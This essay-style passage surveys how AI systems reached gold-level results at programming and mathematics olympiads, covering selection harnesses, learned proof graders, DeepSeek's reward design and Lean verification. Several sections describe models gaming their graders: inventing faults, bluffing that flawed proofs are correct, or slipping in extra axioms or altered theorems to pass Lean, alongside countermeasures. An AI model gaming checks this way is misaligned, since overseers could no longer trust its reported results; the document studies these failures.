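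4. It scored the candidates with a learned grader and marked them down for failing the public examples or the generated tests. A cluster's score was the average of its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it threw out any program for a harder one that disagreed with the solution on the easier inputs.

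OpenAI's staff designed these steps and tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads. Under the students' rules, the system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Random submissions would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same model would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model could therefore write gold-medal solutions when the official judge served as a verifier for that many attempts, but the system could not identify them within 50 submissions.

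Codeforces gives a cleaner division between training and test-time compute, because OpenAI rated the same model with and without selection.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
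| o3, early version, no hand-built procedure | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The extra training added 134 points, and the selection procedure added 407, about three times as much. More than two-thirds of the gain from selection came from a simple filter that checks a program against the examples in the problem statement.

o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, beat o1-ioi without any of this machinery. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow to submit but very likely to be right, so o3 ran both on small inputs and looked for disagreements. OpenAI had built something similar by hand for o1-ioi. Here it emerged from training that rewarded correct programs.

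OpenAI later ran o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. The company attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, which is a slight overstatement, because o3 still wrote 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. But better selection cannot explain the improvement over o1-ioi, because selection can only find good programs that the model has already written, and o1-ioi scored only 362 even with 10,000 submissions. o3 scored higher with about a tenth as many programs. It may have spent more tokens on each one, and its training data was more recent, though OpenAI found no sign of the olympiad's problems in it.

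### The 2025 contests

In 2025 OpenAI entered the IOI's online track with a group of general-purpose models, none trained specifically for the olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. A year earlier, about half the contestants had outscored OpenAI's entry.

OpenAI did not disclose how much compute this took. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, showed what a similar result costs in attempts. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and wrote up to 5,000 programs for each subtask. Like OpenAI, they grouped programs by their outputs. They then held a tournament in which the model looked at one program from each of two clusters and chose the better, and each cluster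 played ten such matches. With the same pool of 5,000 programs per subtask and the usual 50 submissions, the choice of method made an enormous difference:

| How the system picked its submissions | Score on IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Outputs closest to the majority | 314.22 |
| Tournament between clusters | 446.75 |

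Only the tournament with the largest pool reached the gold threshold of 438.3. With 50 programs per subtask, the tournament scored 332.27. Although majority voting had lifted o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, it barely helped here. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, but on the hardest olympiad subtasks correct programs are rare, and the most common behaviour may be a shared mistake.

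OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eight wrong submissions add 160 minutes of penalty time, but penalties only separate teams that solve the same number of problems, so a human team with this record would still have finished first. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last.

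Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, enough for gold. One of them was Problem C, an optimisation task that no university team could solve (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). The best team solved the other 11. Problem C does not pass the third test, because the judges could mark it only by knowing what a correct solution does.

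Later in September 2025, ByteDance and its partners published a much gloomier assessment, *AetherCode*, which collects 456 problems from contests such as the IOI and ICPC. Sixty-seven experienced competitors helped to write its test inputs. ByteDance argued that weak tests in older benchmarks had inflated scores by letting faulty programs pass. The best model it tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 35.5% of the problems with one attempt and 8% of the hard ones.

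The two results are compatible, since a model in 2025 could earn a perfect score at a world final and still usually fail hard problems on a single short attempt. ByteDance gave public models one to four attempts and cut every answer off at 32,768 tokens. Ficek and colleagues later found that strong models write 85,000 to 120,000 tokens on average for an IOI problem.

### Against the strongest competitors

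The IOI and the ICPC are for students, so even first place there is not quite a victory over the best specialists. The AtCoder finals come closer. Their algorithm division has exact problems like those at the ICPC. Their heuristic division has one open-ended problem whose best answer nobody knows, and the judge scores each program on how good its answers are.

In 2025 OpenAI entered only the heuristic division. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) beat its model by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Later an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using several companies' models and $1,300 of compute.

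OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026. For the heuristic division, the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, but stresses that this is hard to predict. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the organisers rerun each final program on inputs not used for the provisional scores, so the final ranking does not depend on tuning a program to the judge's feedback.

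In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system struggled with problems D and E and needed about three hours to solve D. No human solved C or E. The runner-up's total can only have come from A, B and D, which are worth 900, 900 and 2,500 points according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. None of the 12 finalists therefore solved a problem that the runner-up didn't.

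This bears on Cunningham's doubt that imitation can beat whichever person is best on each question. The system beat every finalist on two problems in this set and matched the best finalist on each of the others.

In August 2026 an NVIDIA system did the same at the student level. Ficek and colleagues ran it on the IOI problems while the olympiad was in progress, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4. The best of the nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system's score varies from run to run, which makes its 37-point lead less conclusive. Afterwards the team ran a simpler version five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, but its worst run scored 495.0, just below Xu's score.

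### Hardware, submissions and leaked problems

NVIDIA's system used up to 760 GPUs, while a contestant has one computer. For each problem it wrote 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, or 10,800 over the whole contest. At the average length of the model's answers to the previous year's problems, these would total about 900 million tokens. To generate text 3.7 times as fast, the team stored the model's parameters less precisely, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Ficek and colleagues accept that the system and the contestants did not have equal resources.

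Cost matters when judging how efficiently a machine thinks, but it matters less for the imitation ceiling, which is a claim about what an imitator can produce at all. The cost has also been falling quickly. In October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed two models on general sale, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, at 100% on its set of olympiad problems, for about $5 and $6.50 per test respectively.

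Limits on submissions affect people and machines differently. A wrong answer adds five minutes to a competitor's tie-break time at AtCoder, with no loss of points, and twenty minutes at the ICPC. A person with one idea gains little from being allowed to submit again. A system with hundreds of candidates can use the judge as a verifier, which helps more when the judge gives more detailed feedback. NVIDIA's system submits ten programs and uses the score for each subtask to write new ones. On the 2025 IOI, this raised its larger model's score from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed, the same model went from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 and then stopped improving. The IOI's cap of 50 submissions limits this advantage, but the system still beat every contestant.

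Leaked problems are a concern only for tests that reuse old problems. In ByteDance's results, all eight reasoning models did worse on problems from 2025 than on those from 2024. DeepSeek's model fell from 23.4% to 14.3%. The 2024 problems may have leaked into the training text, or the 56 problems from 2025 may have been harder. Leakage could also have raised the perfect scores that Vals AI lists, since those problems are public. It is not a concern for the 2026 AtCoder and IOI results, because both systems worked on problems that the organisers had just released. The models had practised on thousands of similar problems, as had the finalists.

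On this evidence, AI systems pass the second test in contest programming. The AtCoder result is the strongest evidence because the problems were new, the opponents were among the best in the world, and the margin was too wide for luck to explain.

### How much of the margin comes from RLVR

There is no public answer to how much of the AtCoder result came from the model and how much from the harness. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (a surrounding program) that scales up test-time compute. He added that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. That suggests a better model, but the harness may have improved too.

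NVIDIA published a full breakdown for a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The figures are scores on the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 points.

| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 130 |
| After copying 1.2 million solutions by a stronger model | 280 |
| After RLVR on programming problems | 291 |
| With five rounds of submissions and feedback | 468 |

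Most of the improvement came from copying and test-time compute, and reinforcement learning added 11 points. But the reinforcement learning run had only 39 steps and produced about 40,000 attempts, less than 1% as many as R1-Zero's. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens with a single reward at the end. Without the copying stage, the same method raised the starting model's score only from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 steps.

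The starting model did not catch up when given more attempts. When Ficek and colleagues combined its best results from 200 attempts, with no limit on submissions, it reached 272 points, less than the trained model scored with one attempt. The trained model reached 461 points with 200 attempts. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting models overtook trained ones given enough attempts. However, the starting model Ficek and colleagues used had already been through post-training, and most of the later gain came from copying, which Yue and colleagues also found to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

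NVIDIA could not afford reinforcement learning on programming for its 550-billion-parameter 2026 olympiad model. Instead, it took a checkpoint that it had earlier used as a teacher for RLVR-style reasoning and trained it to copy solutions by GLM-5.2, another developer's model. When each model gets one attempt, the result fits the imitation ceiling quite well, with NVIDIA's model scoring 59.4% on the 2025 problems and GLM-5.2 scoring 66.0%. To outscore the best contestant in 2026, NVIDIA's model needed thousands of attempts and feedback from a judge on which ones worked.

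## Olympiad mathematics written in ordinary language

Entrants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs that people have to read, whereas in programming contests a machine checks whether each submission is right. IMO results therefore show what reinforcement learning can do where no simple program can compute the reward.

The IMO is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students and has run since 1959. Each country sends a team of six, all under 20. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day and only pen and paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. About half the entrants win medals and roughly one in twelve wins gold, so the gold cut-off depends on how hard the problems were. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results* page.

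### Why a proof is harder to check than a number

Problem 3 from 2025 concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Entrants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ c × n holds for every such function and every n. The answer is 4. It is easy to show that c cannot be less than 4, because the function that gives 1 for odd numbers, 16 for 4 and 2 for all other even numbers has the required property, and 16 is four times 4. The hard part is proving that f(n) never exceeds 4n for any such function.

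A model that tried a few small functions and guessed 4 would earn full reward from a verifier with an answer key, but little credit at the olympiad. Other problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but entrants write in ordinary language and leave out steps they consider obvious. A grader has to judge whether a missing step is obvious or is the whole difficulty of the problem.

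The IMO employs graders, called coordinators, to make these judgements. One of them describes the work in the blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). The coordinators for each problem first solve it, then write a marking scheme that assigns points to each kind of partial progress. After reading the scripts, they meet with the leader of each student's team to agree on the score. For one problem in 2024, the first draft of the scheme took most of a day. The scheme worked well because the coordinators had proved that every optimal solution had to follow a narrow pattern. For the function problem in 2025, they spent a long time arguing about a deduction that no student seems to have made, and didn't plan for several mistakes that students made.

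This process works for a few hundred scripts per problem, but training needs far more marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to fall short at the IMO for this reason, saying, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million attempts. At ten minutes per proof, marking that many would take about 880,000 hours, or a year's work for 440 people.

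### Two scores of 35

A month after Tao's remark, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and scored no points on problem 6. A year earlier, a Google DeepMind system that wrote formal proofs had reached the silver standard, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language for it, and it ran for two to three days. In 2025 both companies' models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

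| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Unnamed experimental model |
| Graders | IMO coordinators, using the students' criteria | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI, who agreed on every proof |
| Conditions reported | 4.5-hour time limit, ordinary language throughout | Two 4.5-hour sessions, no internet or tools |
| Training disclosed | New reinforcement learning techniques using multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data | New general-purpose reinforcement learning techniques |
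| Other help disclosed | A collection of good solutions, and hints on approaching IMO problems | Many lines of reasoning in parallel |

Google's score is better established because the graders did not work for the company. But Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that the IMO's review covered only the proofs, not the system that produced them. According to the news agency AFP, the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Both systems also explored several approaches at once, so they may have done far more work in four and a half hours than one student could.

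OpenAI ran its test itself and announced the score before the students' celebrations had ended. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition. Still, OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them for errors.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, point out that 26 of the 630 students scored higher than both systems, including five who got full marks. The other 46 gold medallists scored 35, the same as the systems. The 2025 problems made this score hard to interpret. Problems 1 to 5 were unusually accessible, which is why the gold cut-off was the highest since 2005, and problem 6 was so hard that only six students solved it completely. vEnhance regretted that the contest had no problems of intermediate difficulty, which might have shown a model's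 limits.

The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles, but the best one takes 2,112. Alexander Wei, who developed the technique behind OpenAI's result, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that models were better at problems that break into many small steps than at those that need a leap of insight, as hard combinatorics problems often do.

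The result was also less of a jump than it seemed. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, tested publicly available models on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points, and none of the others averaged more than 7. But Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve problems 1 to 5 correctly by having it work in several stages, with hints on two of them. Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think had realised a potential that earlier models already had. Yue and colleagues saw something similar when they gave base models more attempts.

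### OpenAI's claim to have gone beyond verifiable rewards

In announcing the olympiad result, Wei said that progress on long proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. This differs from the usual explanation for the progress of reasoning models since 2024, which is that developers found rewards a program can compute. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had backed the project because its technique was producing gains on "hard-to-verify tasks". If he is right, the olympiad gold is evidence for a method that applies more widely than RLVR, and it weakens the objection that reinforcement learning can pass human level only where a program can check the answer.

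In an online discussion among AI researchers and commentators, one participant doubted the claim, arguing that mathematical proofs are a poor example of a task that is hard to verify. Anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it, so training might have built something like a proof checker inside the model. The participant added that earlier specialised systems had done well on olympiad problems, which suggested that the contest did not require general intelligence. The sceptic wanted to see results on tasks with no formal standard of correctness, such as acting as an agent in the real world, and said OpenAI's secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the technique was general or depended on proofs being either valid or not.

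Another participant replied that OpenAI meant only that proofs were much harder to check than numbers, since they run to several pages and an expert may need hours to grade them. This is a fair reading and makes the claim more modest. Proofs have an exact standard of correctness, unlike essays or business plans, but none of these can be checked quickly. The exact standard matters for training because competent graders will usually agree, as OpenAI's three medallists did on every proof.

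Some evidence suggests that the technique was general. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train the company's ChatGPT Agent and the model that came second in the AtCoder heuristic finals that month. But AtCoder scores every program automatically, so success there does not show that the system can learn without a verifier. ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, is a better example, but OpenAI did not say how much the technique contributed.

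Deep Think wrote polished, textbook-style proofs, whereas OpenAI's model wrote in clipped, often ungrammatical sentences, with repeated reassurances that it was on the right track. OpenAI's model proved the geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra, while Deep Think used a classical Euclidean argument. Wei called the OpenAI model's style "a little atrocious" and said his team had not tried hard to make it readable. Some online commenters guessed that the style reflected whatever had scored the proofs during training, which would fit R1-Zero's tendency to mix languages.

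### Training a model to mark proofs

OpenAI and Google have not explained how they rewarded proofs, but DeepSeek published a complete method in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that models trained only on final answers judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious flaws. They set out to train a model that could find errors without seeing a correct solution, as human mathematicians can. They call this model a verifier, but it is a learned grader and can be wrong.

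The error rate of such a grader matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every correct proof and 5% of the flawed ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct proofs and 495 flawed ones, so about five-sixths of the rewarded proofs are wrong. If it accepts only 0.1% of the flawed proofs, about nine-tenths of the rewarded proofs are correct. A grader that is accurate enough for easy problems can therefore teach a model to write convincing but wrong proofs on hard ones.

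DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had one of its models write solutions. Mathematicians marked a sample of them with a simple scheme:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof,
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps,
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a major omission.

A solution that relied on a published result without proving it could not get full marks. The grader was then trained with reinforcement learning. It read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a mark s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's mark. If the expert gave a proof 0, the grader's reward was 1 for a mark of 0, 0.5 for a mark of 0.5 and 0 for a mark of 1.

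This bears on Wei's claim because the grader is itself trained on a reward that a program can compute, by checking the grader's mark against a known one. DeepSeek's method goes beyond verifiable rewards for the model that writes the proofs, but it first trains the grader with something very close to RLVR.

The grader could still earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing faults that the proof did not contain. DeepSeek therefore asked the mathematicians to rate the grader's reports as well, and trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark. It multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality score of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. However, the second model also produced these quality scores, so part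 of the rise may reflect the grader learning to write reports that this model scores highly.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

DeepSeek then used the grader's mark as the reward for a model that writes proofs, which it trained with GRPO. When this model marked its own work, it tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found errors. DeepSeek therefore required it to write an assessment after each proof and changed the reward to

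R = 0.76 × (grader's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own mark) × (quality of its assessment),

where accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two marks. A response in the wrong format earned nothing. If the assessment gets full marks for quality, the formula works out as follows:

| Grader's mark for the proof | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
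| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot solve a problem earns a higher reward by admitting it than by bluffing, but it does best by finding and fixing its errors before answering. Writing and checking therefore become part of the same chain of thought. If a proof is either right or worthless, the formula still favours giving it a mark of 1 when the model thinks it has only a 60% chance of being right.

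OpenAI's model showed a similar habit of admitting when it could not solve a problem, although the company has not said how the model acquired it. After using a great deal of compute on problem 6, the model answered that it did not have a solution. Noam Brown, another member of the team, told Sequoia Capital that a Stanford mathematics professor had been sending him the same hard problem with every new model. The olympiad model could not solve it either, but it was the first to acknowledge this.

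As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, so the grader has to improve too. To automate the marking, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second model to check any faults it reported. If enough of those reports held up, the proof got the low mark. If no run found a real fault, it got a 1. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. DeepSeek says spot checks agreed well with expert opinion but gives no figure.

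Repeated reading helps a great deal if the readings are independent. A grader that notices a subtle error only 10% of the time would miss it in all 64 readings with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But the readings all come from one model, and if it has never learned to recognise some kind of error, all 64 will miss it. Training on the resulting labels will then reinforce the mistake.

The experts' marks thus bring human judgement back into the reward, and Silver and Sutton say that rewards of this kind create a ceiling. Their objection is weaker for proofs than for moves in Go, because graders who can follow each step of a proof can confirm that it works and reward it, even if they would never have thought of the method themselves.

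### What DeepSeek's model achieved

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the two skills in a search. The model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that had found faults, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. A full search would produce about 8,300 proofs of a single problem and, at 64 analyses per proof, more than 500,000 analyses.

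With this search the model solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025, matching the two companies' 35 points. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the learned grader. But the problems and their solutions had been public for months, the model had no exam time limit, and DeepSeek had chosen the markers. The 28-point lead over the best undergraduate is also less impressive than it looks. Wei said that Putnam problems were easier than IMO problems for OpenAI's model, because they rely more on knowledge and allow less time for each one.

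Shao and colleagues also show that the model can pick out its best work. It made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems that the IMO had considered for 2024, then chose the attempt it rated highest for each problem. The chosen proofs scored much better than the average attempt. o1-ioi, OpenAI's first olympiad programming system, had lacked this ability. However, DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained the model to get high scores from that grader.

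The results are good evidence that a learned grader can support gold-level proof writing. They do not measure how much the training added, because DeepSeek compared its model with other companies' models and not with the model it started from, using the same search. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for its model.

Other developers have since published their methods. In September 2026, NVIDIA released one that uses three versions of its Nemotron 3 model over several rounds of proof search. According to *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方* (郑, 2026), the method needs 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, so most academic groups cannot run it even though it is freely available.

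### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), solved all six problems for a full score of 42. The gold cut-off was 29, and only seven of the 666 students got full marks. According to 量子位's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026), the model worked entirely in ordinary language and was the second in the world, after Google's Gemini, to receive an official gold certification.

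According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The score is therefore as well established as Google's was in 2025, but the ban on human help is harder to confirm because the published accounts rely on RedNote's own statement.

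The model was also not especially large. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of RedNote's dots3 family. In August RedNote released the weights of a sibling with 280 billion parameters, only 16 billion of them active at a time (字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026)). That is less than half as many parameters as R1-Zero has. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) credits the perfect score to a self-correction mechanism, which fits DeepSeek's finding that a model does better when it looks for its own errors.

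Two former gold medallists of China's national olympiad praised the model's solutions as compact and elegant, and 量子位 singles out an unconventional induction argument on problem 3. This is a small sign that the training does not confine a model to standard methods, though someone may have used the argument before. No score on problems with known solutions can pass the third test.

The best evidence on the second test is that a machine has equalled the world's best school-age competitors, since no student can score more than 42. Professional mathematicians are a stronger comparison group, and the contest does not test much of what they do. Wei estimated in 2025 that an olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half, while a research result takes the same person, years later, about 1,500 hours.

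Huawei said that its system, Celia, had also scored 100%, but AFP's report does not say who marked the proofs. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more systems and reported on LinkedIn that all of them had earned full marks. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up whose prover writes formal proofs. AFP gives no details of how these proofs were marked either. The marking matters because an untrained reader, or another language model, can easily overlook a gap that would lose a student several points.

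Cheaper models still fell well short of a perfect score. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight of them on the 2026 problems and had graders mark the proofs without knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off. GLM-5.2, the model whose solutions NVIDIA had copied for its programming system, scored 21, with full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and nothing on the other three. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median student.

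## Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians and trained grading models can both overlook a gap in a proof. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step, almost removes that risk, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

### A theorem and its proof in Lean

Here is the claim that for every natural number there is a larger one, with a complete proof:

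```
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, m > n := by
  refine ⟨n + 1, ?_⟩
  exact Nat.lt_add_one n
```

The top line names and states the theorem, with ∃ standing for "there exists". The middle line gives n + 1 as the larger number and leaves a gap, written ?_, where the proof that it is larger should go. Lean then displays the remaining goal, n + 1 > n. The bottom line proves that goal with a fact from Lean's library, that any number is less than itself plus one. If the middle line gave n instead of n + 1, Lean would accept the line, but the remaining goal would be n > n, which is false and cannot be proved.

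Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof against the basic rules of logic. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how unusual the method is, which makes Lean close to an ideal verifier. On hard problems, where correct proofs are rare, even a fairly accurate learned grader can end up rewarding mostly wrong ones. Lean accepts practically no flawed proofs, so the rewarded ones are correct even if the model succeeds once in a million attempts.

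### Where error can still enter

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its writer intended. For example, 0 − 1 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so the claim that n − 1 is always less than n fails when n is 0.

In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler error in the revision history of a statistical learning project. The theorem concerned a running total of random amounts, each of which averages zero given everything known beforehand. An early version also required each amount to be known beforehand. An amount that is known in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only totals that never change. Lean correctly accepted the proof because the theorem was true. The project later corrected the condition so that each amount becomes known only afterwards.

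Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and judged that 110 did not match the mathematics they were supposed to express. They deliberately searched for repaired and withdrawn theorems, so this is not an error rate for Lean projects in general. Of the six language models they tested as reviewers, the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the cases correctly. GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, had made the first judgement on every case and passed only the uncertain ones to a person, so the score partly measures agreement between two related models. Reviewing whether a statement matches the intended mathematics is far less reliable than checking a proof.

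Lean proofs can also assume published theorems without proving them. Axiom Math, a start-up whose program AxiomProver writes Lean proofs, describes several of its 2026 results as verified "assuming existing literature". For these results, Lean has confirmed only that the new result follows from the old ones, which could be wrong. While formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, part of the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one of its assertions. Other proofs of the theorem remain valid, and the classification is unaffected.

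A model might also get a proof accepted by adding an extra axiom or changing the theorem. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, prevents this. Comparator compiles the submission in isolation, confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy, allows only approved axioms and then checks the proof with Lean's kernel. These checks don't help if the trusted copy itself misstates the intended theorem.

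### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method to proving theorems in Lean. David Silver, who makes the strongest case that the imitation ceiling exists, advised the project.

People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind first had to make its own supply of Lean problems. It fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean statements, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the resulting training set contained 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for each original.

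Many of the translations must have been inaccurate, but this did little harm during training. *DeepMind's latest*, a November 2025 article on the system, explains that badly translated problems were still useful because AlphaProof earned a reward for a disproof as well as for a proof. If the translator turned a sensible problem into the claim that n − 1 < n for every natural number, the system could practise by proving that it fails at 0. The problems did not need to come with answers, since Lean checks whatever the system finds.

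AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. Its language model suggests possible next steps. Lean rejects the illegal ones and works out the remaining goals for the others, and the search follows the more promising branches. In the example above, it would find that offering n cannot lead to a proof, while offering n + 1 leaves one easy goal. Each completed proof or disproof reinforces the language model. The reward includes a penalty for every step, which favours shorter proofs.

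DeepSeek had tried this kind of search on ordinary text and failed, partly because it could not train a model to judge unfinished reasoning accurately. Lean makes the judgement easier because it has checked every step so far and lists what is left to prove. The system still has to learn which goals are worth pursuing, but it never builds on an invalid step.

DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems over the weeks before the 2024 olympiad and kept training it during the contest. When the system could not solve a problem, it generated variations, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it found a full solution. For the 2025 olympiad's function problem, which requires a proof that f(n) never exceeds 4n, variations could include the case where n is prime and the weaker claim that f(n) never exceeds some larger multiple of n.

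Training on variations of a problem can help a model that fails every attempt at the original. After learning from a success on an easier variation, the model may succeed on a harder one. The curriculum that Cai and colleagues tested used solutions from a stronger model for the same purpose. AlphaProof does not need such solutions, because Lean can check its proofs even of variations that nobody has solved. The method requires a separate training run for each hard problem.

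### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of them was the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. It combines a language model that suggests extra points to draw with a symbolic engine that derives consequences from the diagram. On this problem, the system added a point E that forms a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which produced several pairs of similar triangles. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on computer-generated examples. Before the contest, the system could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

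Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, with full marks on each of the four problems they solved. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. Two mathematicians with IMO gold medals, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions. Gowers said that one non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

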